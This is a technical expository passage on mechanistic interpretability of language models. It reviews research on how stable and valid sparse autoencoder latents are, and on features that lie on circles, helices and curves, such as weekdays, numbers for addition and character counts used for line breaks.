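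It makes sense that some of these are dense. Every token has a position in its sentence, for example, and the model needs this to predict a full stop. Layer 25 had about 105 dense latents, since the 21 dense alphabet latents made up 20% of the total. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so more than ten dense latents are active on an average token in that layer.

The nullspace latents track directions that barely change the score of any particular token but add to the length of the activation vector. The model divides this vector by a measure of its size before computing the final scores, so a large component in these directions shrinks everything else and makes the model less certain of its prediction. When Sun and colleagues ablated one pair of these latents, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the divisor fixed, as expected if the latents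 act through the divisor.

The context-binding latents are harder to reconcile with a dictionary of fixed meanings. One pair of opposite latents seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge which of the two ideas each continuation favoured. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a direction may work like a slot for the current topic, although it could also have one abstract meaning that nobody has recognized.

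Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and the retraining experiment does not rule this out. They also based most of their classification on a single model.

Still, the position and nullspace latents are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that every direction is rarely occupied. More accurately, a fairly small group of directions is occupied much of the time, while most others are rarely occupied. The sparse sum allows for this because it limits only the number of non-zero strengths per token.

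The number of dense latents rises in Gemma's last two layers, while BERT's vectors become sparser towards the end. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measure different things. A layer can have more directions that are active on many tokens and still have fewer active directions per token. The models also differ in what they predict.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

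Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) presented research on a narrower group of directions. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after being told to introspect, the method found "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

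The method, called the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary at each layer. The researchers calculate how a small change in the activation vector would change the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones, and average this effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J. For a token with output vector u, the direction is

v = Jᵀu

Moving the activation vector along v makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to produce that token now or later.

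There are more tokens than dimensions, so an activation vector can be written as a sum of these directions in many ways, as in the toy case of "Canada". The paper reports that only a relatively small number of these directions are strongly active at a time. It therefore defines the J-space as the set of all sums of at most k of these directions with non-negative coefficients. But it describes the choice of k as "somewhat arbitrary" and varies it between experiments, so k is a chosen setting, like the L0 of a TopK SAE.

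"Strongly active" is also a less exact condition than having a non-zero strength, and closer to what a weighted count measures. The paper found that this small group matters for more complex reasoning, which the model struggled with when the J-space was suppressed, although it could still write fluently. However, most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so even an exact count within it would not give the total number of occupied directions. The J-space probably excludes signals such as a token's position in its sentence, which are active on many tokens but correspond to no particular word.

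## Whether the learned dictionary is the model's own

Many SAE latents have clear labels, and a few of them at a time reconstruct activation vectors fairly well. For their dictionary vectors to be the model's own concept directions, the fifth claim must hold, that there is one correct list of directions, and SAEs must find that list. An SAE with the wrong L0 can learn the wrong directions. If SAEs with a sensible L0 do find the list, researchers can test for several expected results. Retraining an SAE from a new starting point should give the same latents. A larger dictionary should add latents to a smaller one without rearranging it. A latent should fire wherever its concept occurs, and an SAE with random parts should score much worse than a fully trained one.

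### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE's encoder and dictionary vectors start training with random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activation vectors in the same order and changed only the seed. The two SAEs in their main comparison had 32,768 latents each and were trained on the output of one feed-forward network in Pythia-160M.

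Latents have no fixed order, so the seventh latent in one SAE may correspond to the twenty-thousandth in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore used a standard algorithm that pairs the latents one-to-one to maximize the average cosine between partners. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the dictionary vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

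Only 42% of the latents passed this test. For two SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The matches can't be accidental, because in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best of 32,768 random vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. The latents without a match are harder to interpret. Perhaps the model has far more features than the SAE has latents, and each run learns a different subset. If there were 78,000 features, all equally likely to be learned, two SAEs with 32,768 latents would share 42% of their latents even if every latent were correct. But then only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, of latents would be absent from all eight other SAEs, instead of the observed 35%. So training must find some latents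 much more reliably than others. The rarely found ones could belong to a long tail of features that training seldom learns, or they could be accidents of a single run.

Some of the unmatched latents have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a judge model using its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at identifying which passages activated it. The latent paired with it in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Latents that recurred in more SAEs had better scores on average, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear in another SAE.

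The overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents recurred, though in smaller dictionaries. Agreement between runs does not prove that the latents are correct, because two runs with the same biased objective can produce the same error. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs are weaker evidence than similarities between independent ones.

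### Adding latents to the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. Most of their tests used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

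A simplified version of "Canada" that leaves out the initial letter shows what stitching can reveal. Here, x = (13, 9) is the sum of a country term (9, 12) and a noun term (4, −3). A small SAE with only a country latent returns (9, 12), with a squared error of 25.

| Change to the small SAE | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 12) | 25 |
| Add a latent for nouns | (13, 9) | 0 |
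| Add a latent for American countries | (18, 24) | 250 |
| Replace "country" with "American country" | (9, 12) | 25 |

The noun latent adds information that the small SAE lacked. The latent for American countries has the same direction as "country" in this example and repeats information the small SAE already had, so it only works as a replacement.

Leask and colleagues found both new latents and latents with counterparts in a smaller SAE when they compared real SAEs trained on GPT-2. As a quick test, they treated a latent as new if its cosine with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. They moved from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps. At each step, replacing the smaller SAE's latents with their counterparts reduced the error on average. Adding the new latents did too, which means the smaller SAEs had missed some information altogether.

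Latents in a larger dictionary can also split or combine those in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues had already seen a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Leask and colleagues found latents in the larger SAEs that each resembled several latents from a smaller SAE, like the combined entries for coloured shapes in Smith's example.

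To look for such combinations directly, they trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first, treating each one as an activation vector. This meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs.

The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence than the stitching result. A model could have a single feature for Einstein whose direction overlaps with those for scientists and Germany because the overlap is useful, as with "Christmas" and "December". A meta-SAE would break up that direction too. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, so the parts it finds may depend on its own size and sparsity. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

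### The letter L and the word "lion"

Before *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin co-wrote *A is for Absorption* (2024), which studies a related failure called absorption. It uses the first letters of words as its test case because the correct answer is known for every word.

Suppose the model represents "starts with L" along (1, 0) and the word "lion" along (0, 1), both with strength 1. Then "lamp" has the activation vector (1, 0) and "lion" has (1, 1). An SAE could learn two different dictionaries for these vectors:

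| | Correct dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the L latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector of the lion latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Strengths on "lamp" | L: 1 | L: 1 |
| Strengths on "lion" | L: 1, lion: 1 | lion: 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both vectors exactly, but the second needs only one latent for "lion". This lowers the L1 penalty on "lion" from 2 to 1.41, so training favors the second dictionary. The encoder can easily keep the L latent inactive on "lion". For example, with the encoder vector (1, −1), the L latent outputs 1 on "lamp" and 0 on "lion".

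The L latent still fires only on words that start with L, so its label looks right, even judging by its strongest examples. But using it to find L words would miss "lion", and ablating it would not remove the first-letter information from "lion", because the other latent carries it there.

To measure such failures in the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first checked whether a letter had split across several latents. They trained a classifier on the one latent that best predicted the letter, then on the best two, and so on. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose sharply from one latent to two for L, but stayed roughly constant for N. They then calculated an absorption rate that accounted for these splits. Absorption was more common in sparser SAEs and in larger ones. So enlarging the dictionary, which helps with missing information, can make individual latents less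 reliable.

### Scores that random parts can match

Instability and absorption show that SAEs can learn the wrong latents. Other experiments examine whether the usual tests can detect this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports similar scores for trained and random transformers. A transformer with random weights can score well because it still gives each token its own embedding. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "Canada", and the label "the word Canada" will predict that latent's activations well. The similar scores don't mean that a trained model's latents are meaningless, since the model may well use a latent for "Canada".

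Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the transformer and made parts of the SAE random. They first ran a test on synthetic data, for which they knew the correct directions. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. They then tested whether four types of SAE could find the directions, given the correct dictionary size and a target L0 of 20.

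In the first version of the data, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a type that learns nested dictionaries of different sizes) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the feature directions. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions.

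In the second version, some features were tens of thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages give rare and common features equal weight. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for about 50% to 60% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE that misses most of the features can therefore still describe much of what is active at any one time. But this doesn't help someone looking for a rare concept, such as one that matters for safety.

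The synthetic test is also probably harder than real activations. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.45, five times as large as with 20 active features in 2,304 dimensions. At a threshold of 0.5, projecting onto the correct directions would give about 420 false readings per vector. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data, with correlated features, could only be more difficult. Correlations may make the task harder, but a lower ratio of active features to dimensions would make it easier. Still, TopK's near-perfect result on equally common features shows that the directions could be found, so the task's difficulty doesn't fully explain the worse results of the other three methods.

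For the tests on real activations, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary vectors keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each dictionary vector can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder vectors keep their random starting values, while the thresholds and the dictionary vectors learn.

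The abstract reports that these baselines match full SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on classifying text with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline figure is the best score on that test, and no single baseline achieves all three. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on classification, where guessing gives 0.50, but only 0.55 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on classification. Across all layers, models and baselines, the full SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and in 20 of 30 on editing.

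The baselines are also less random than they sound. Let r be a dictionary vector's random starting value and t a concept direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The vector

v = 0.8r + 0.6t

has length one and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with r, so the soft-frozen decoder allows it. Its cosine with the concept direction is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so v has learned a great deal about t.

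Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen vector can exactly reach a given concept direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". But the calculation covers only a perfect match, and a cosine of 0.8 allows a vector to turn by up to 37 degrees. They also tried stricter limits, which partly answers this objection. The table shows those results alongside their scores for a completely frozen decoder, all for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

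| Minimum cosine with the random start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular target | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The editing score falls slowly as the decoder vectors are given less freedom to move, then drops sharply when they are frozen. The score averages how well an edit changes one fact about a city, such as its country, and how well it preserves other facts, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. Compared with that baseline, the frozen decoder achieves little, and the full SAE's advantage of 0.16 is most of the possible gain over doing nothing. Letting the vectors move slightly is evidently enough for useful edits, but some learning of the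 directions is necessary.

The editing scores for the other layer of Gemma and for Llama-3-8B are almost uninformative, since even full SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen decoder on Llama explains none of the variance and classifies text at chance level, yet scores 0.485 on editing. The baselines match the full SAEs here because neither does much better than making no edit.

Another reason the classification score barely responds to the limits is that it depends on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is trained without limits in every row of the table. Interpretability scores also depend on when latents fire. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, and the classification score was 0.64. Random dictionary vectors can therefore look meaningful if their activations are well chosen, but random encoder vectors do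 noticeably worse.

The results undermine the common practice of citing good interpretability and classification scores as evidence that an SAE has found the model's directions. Interpretability scores hardly change when the directions must stay close to random ones, and classification scores fall only modestly even when the directions are completely random. An early abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* went further and concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The current version criticizes how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than SAEs in general, which fits the evidence better.

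Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that after 5% of a JumpReLU SAE's training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86, while most dictionary vectors were still near their random starting values. If the vectors stay there until the end of training, that would help explain why different seeds give different latents. But they trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion and found that longer training increased agreement between seeds. Longer training might therefore also widen the gap between full SAEs and the frozen baselines.

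### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the correct dictionary describes the vectors more efficiently than any other. This alone doesn't explain why SAEs learn different dictionaries, so they also prove what they call the recovery principle, which covers SAEs too small to hold every feature. A feature appears in such an SAE if it is common enough compared with all the features the SAE has no room for. As the SAE grows, it should recover more features, starting with the most common.

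Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an invented vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin "sidewalktree", but would then also need a word for the absence of a sidewalk to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better, as long as trees sometimes occur without sidewalks and sidewalks without trees. Similarly, a small SAE should do best by learning the model's common features instead of mixtures of features.

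The guarantee is weak, though. Suppose the frequency of the feature ranked i is proportional to 1/i², and set the unknown constant in the theorem to 1, which is generous. The theorem then guarantees only that an SAE with 100 latents contains the 10 most common features, and that one with 10,000 latents contains the 100 most common. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs recover a much larger share in simulations. The theorem also assumes that the SAE uses the correct sparsity and that its error is close to the lowest possible. The SAEs that failed on Korznikov and colleagues' equally common features left a third of the variance unexplained, although the correct dictionary would have left none, so their failure doesn't contradict the theorem.

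Three predictions follow from the theory:

1. Many latents in a small SAE should have counterparts in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets.
3. A large enough SAE should have latents for both general concepts and their special cases, even if a medium-sized one has lost the general latent through splitting.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors, and counted two latents as a match if their dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

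To test the first prediction, they checked how many latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs. About 73% did for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron. These shares depend somewhat on sparsity, falling to 59% and 64% when they retrained the small SAEs with 128 active latents instead of 32. They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a new seed, which allows a comparison with Paulo and Belrose.

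| Latents in the SAE | Match in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Match in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

Nearly half the latents in an SAE with 32,768 latents have no match in another SAE that differs only in its random seed. The match rate with larger SAEs is only slightly lower, so much of the apparent effect of size at this point may be due to the seed.

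The theory also predicts which latents should persist, and the evidence for this prediction is better. In the three SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. Paulo and Belrose's results on this point are less clear. Their most frequent latents appeared in all nine SAEs and their rarest in only one, but across the whole dictionary, latents that matched better tended to fire less often.

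To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one made up only of datasets built from Wikipedia and one that excluded those datasets. Between 26% and 59% of latents had matches across collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which vectors vary most, the match rate never exceeded 15% and was mostly 0%. This is an easy baseline to beat, because small changes in the data can rotate principal components that explain similar amounts of variance. Clustering the vectors would have been a harder baseline, since texts about football, for example, probably form a cluster in any large collection.

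Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction using first letters. At each SAE size, they found the latent that best identified words starting with "a", then checked how often it fired on words with particular second letters.

| Latents in the SAE | Words starting with "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The medium-sized SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its general latent for "a" mostly did not activate on those words. In the largest SAE, the general latent activated on them again, and the specific latents remained. Peng and colleagues compare the medium-sized SAE's latents to molecules, such as "a plus ab", and say a larger SAE has room for the separate atoms. Recovery was also best at the two largest sizes when averaged over letters, places and biological species.

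If the pattern holds, the absorption in Gemma Scope could be a problem of medium-sized SAEs. But the larger SAEs in this experiment also had more active latents (128 rather than 32). When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the general latent no longer disappeared. They acknowledge that splitting may mainly come from too few active latents. This result supports the existence of a recoverable feature for "a", but the latent may have returned because more latents were active, not because the SAE was larger.

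The theorem also avoids absorption partly by assumption. With z for the strengths and a for the directions, the vector for "lion" can always be written in two ways:

z(L)·a(L) + z(lion)·a(lion) = [z(L) − z(lion)]·a(L) + z(lion)·[a(lion) + a(L)]

The right-hand side describes absorption. If both strengths are equal, the L latent is inactive. An SAE can use this description only if z(L) is never smaller than z(lion), because an SAE's strengths can't be negative. Peng and colleagues rule out this description by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. Whether real features behave this way is an open question, and the answer could differ between pairs of concepts.

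The two sides disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. At 32,768 latents, Paulo and Belrose matched 42% of latents in Pythia using both encoder and dictionary vectors, and Peng and colleagues matched 54% in Gemini using dictionary vectors alone. Both rates are far higher than arbitrary dictionaries would produce, but too low to treat a single SAE as the list of a model's features. The theory explains the unmatched latents as rare features and mixtures, but it doesn't predict how many there should be. The first two predictions would be hard to refute, because "many" matches could mean 70% or 26%.

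A latent that recurs across seeds, sizes and datasets is unlikely to be an accident of training, but it may still reflect the text more than the model. Peng and colleagues found that about 11,000 latents (8%) in the largest Gemini SAE had activations closely matching those of a latent in the largest Nemotron SAE. They suggest that different models may build their representations from the same atoms. Latents that track common topics in the text would also produce matches, and repeating the comparison on models with random weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

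Peng and colleagues studied the final outputs of embedding models. No later layer reads these vectors, so ablating a latent could not show whether the model relies on it in further computation. They name the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory. There, researchers could select the latents that recur and then check by ablation whether the model depends on them more than on the rest.

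## Concepts that do not fit a single direction

In the sparse sum, each concept has one direction and one strength, which suits concepts that vary only in strength. But the days of the week return to their starting point after seven steps, which steady movement along a straight line cannot do.

### Weekdays on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day n at the point (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)).

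| Day | Number | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) |

No fixed vector can represent "one day later" for every day of the week. If adding a vector v to any day gave the next day, adding it seven times to Monday would give Monday again, so 7v, and therefore v, would be zero. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, moving one day later is a rotation of about 51 degrees from any starting day.

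To find the day three days after Saturday, add the angle for 3 to the angle for 5. The coordinates of the sum are

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(0.43) = 0.62

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(0.43) = 0.78

which is Tuesday. Both coordinates of each angle are necessary for this calculation.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, and their example is latitude and longitude. It is also reducible if it is a mixture of separate cases, one of which needs fewer dimensions, and their example is breeds of dog, each with its own direction. A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. The weekday circle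 fails the first condition because a day whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

The second condition is harder to apply. A line passes through any two of the seven points for the days of the week, so a strict reading could treat those two days as the simpler case. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of irreducibility by how much information the two coordinates share at the rotation that minimizes it, and by how many of the points fit into one narrow band. They acknowledge that this degree may be subjective.

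### Finding the circles and testing their use

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that do not fit a single direction. They expected an SAE to cover a circle with many similar dictionary vectors, because two would require both latents to be active at once. They grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their dictionary vectors, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the directions in which the rebuilt vectors varied most.

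In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle. Two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. Mistral also had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other groups with a clear meaning. Such features may be rare, or the method may miss them.

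"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tests whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so it has the circles but can't use them for this task.

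In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then moved the activation vector at the day's token to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector. The position on the circle is therefore enough for the model to identify which day the question is about. The experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on the circle alone, because averaging the rest removes any other information about the day that it might use.

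Two further results suggest that the model uses the circle as a whole rather than as seven separate labels. When Engels and colleagues moved the vector to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. In text about "very late on Monday", the vector for Monday lay closer to Tuesday's.

### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition doesn't return to its starting point, but the last digit of a number does. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that the activation vector for a number a combines a straight line with four circles:

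x ≈ C·[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Each column of the matrix C is a direction. The researchers call this representation a generalized helix because the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix if there were only one circle.

For 27 + 15, the circle with period 10 places 27 at 0.7 of a turn and 15 at 0.5. These add up to 1.2 turns, so the sum ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 0.42 of a turn, and the linear term can distinguish 42 from 142.

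To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with a different first number and replaced that number's activation vector with the helix's prediction for a. They measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer for a. For comparison, they repeated the test with the full original vector for a, with as many principal components as the helix has terms, and with a polynomial curve with that same number of terms. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

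| Task | Whole vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The evidence for the helix is strong in addition and subtraction, where it clearly beats both alternatives. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. But in integer division and multiplication, the helix does little or no better than a polynomial without any circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the helix may not capture all the structure.

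They also traced the addition through GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later feed-forward networks turn it into the answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's vector better than 27 principal components did. This fits the proposed algorithm well, though other researchers had argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in individual neurons.

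### Counting characters along a curve

Concepts that aren't cyclical can also need several dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model must count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In the paper's example, the line has 42 characters and a limit of 50, so "aluminum." doesn't fit.

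When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Yet a linear probe predicts the count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, which many researchers would take as evidence that the count lies along one direction. A curve can rise steadily in one direction while bending in others, so a successful probe doesn't rule out curvature.

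The model uses these dimensions to predict line breaks. When the researchers changed only the six-dimensional subspace, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, the model's prediction about the line break changed. Ablating the subspace greatly increased the model's errors where a line break came next but had little effect elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough to represent 150 counts. The first is resolution. If the counts lay along one direction with enough space between neighbours, the vector for 150 would be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activation vectors, which makes such differences in length hard to use. Vectors on a curve can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

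The second is comparison, which an attention head does by multiplying vectors derived from two tokens. If the count and the width were each stored as a single number, the head could only multiply the two. A count of 42 on a line of 50 would give 2,100, while a count of 50 on a line of 80 would give 4,000, although the first line is much closer to its end. If the count and width are stored as angles on a circle, the product is the cosine of their difference, which is highest when they match. Shifting one of the angles slightly moves this peak to where a few characters remain.

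The researchers found attention heads that do this with the model's more complicated curves. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for count and width had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads transformed them, the vectors for counts slightly below a given width had cosine similarities of almost 1 with the vector for that width. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

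Later in the network, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary, like that of an ordinary linear probe, then separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. The model therefore uses the curve to count and compare, and a linear rule to make the final decision.

### Steering across a curve

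Curvature also matters for steering, because moving activations in a straight line between two points on a curve takes them off the curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. With the standard deviation held at 100, the activation vectors moved along a smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700.

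Adding half the difference between the average vectors for 300 and 700 moved the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500, as intended, but made the predictions much more spread out. Moving the vector along the curve instead kept the spread closer to its original value.

The extra spread probably comes from the final rescaling or from how the model's predictions differ from normal distributions, for example in their tails. The concept itself does not make it inevitable. The steering was applied at the last layer, where adding vectors adds log-probabilities, apart from the rescaling. Averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with the same spread gives, up to a constant, the log-probabilities of a normal distribution halfway between them with that spread. Linear steering should therefore have worked if the model's predictions had been exactly normal and the rescaling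 harmless.

### Information in the length of a vector

All the curves so far lie in low-dimensional linear subspaces. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code in small recurrent networks that doesn't fit even this looser description. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. A GRU must store the whole sequence in one vector before it starts repeating.

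The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and recorded its position by the size of its contribution. Let a be (1, 0) and b be (0, 1), and let the first three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence b, a, b then becomes

1·(0, 1) + 0.1·(1, 0) + 0.01·(0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01)

The largest contribution is from b, so the network outputs b first. Subtracting (0, 1) leaves (0.1, 0.01), so the next symbol is a. Subtracting (0.1, 0) leaves (0, 0.01), so the third symbol is b again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to remove one layer before it can decode the next. Projecting the original vector onto b gives 1.01, which mixes the first and third positions.

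They tested three explanations by changing symbols in the stored sequence. The first assigns a separate linear subspace to each position, and the second assigns one to each pair of neighbouring symbols. To test the third, they changed the vector by the difference between two symbols, scaled for the position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Size of the network's vector | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Onion |
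|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion intervention also works in the large networks, which have linear subspaces for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the small networks use one is that the intervention succeeds and both linear explanations fail. The researchers also checked that their linear method could succeed on networks this small by testing it on some that were trained to decode the sequence without receiving their own previous outputs.

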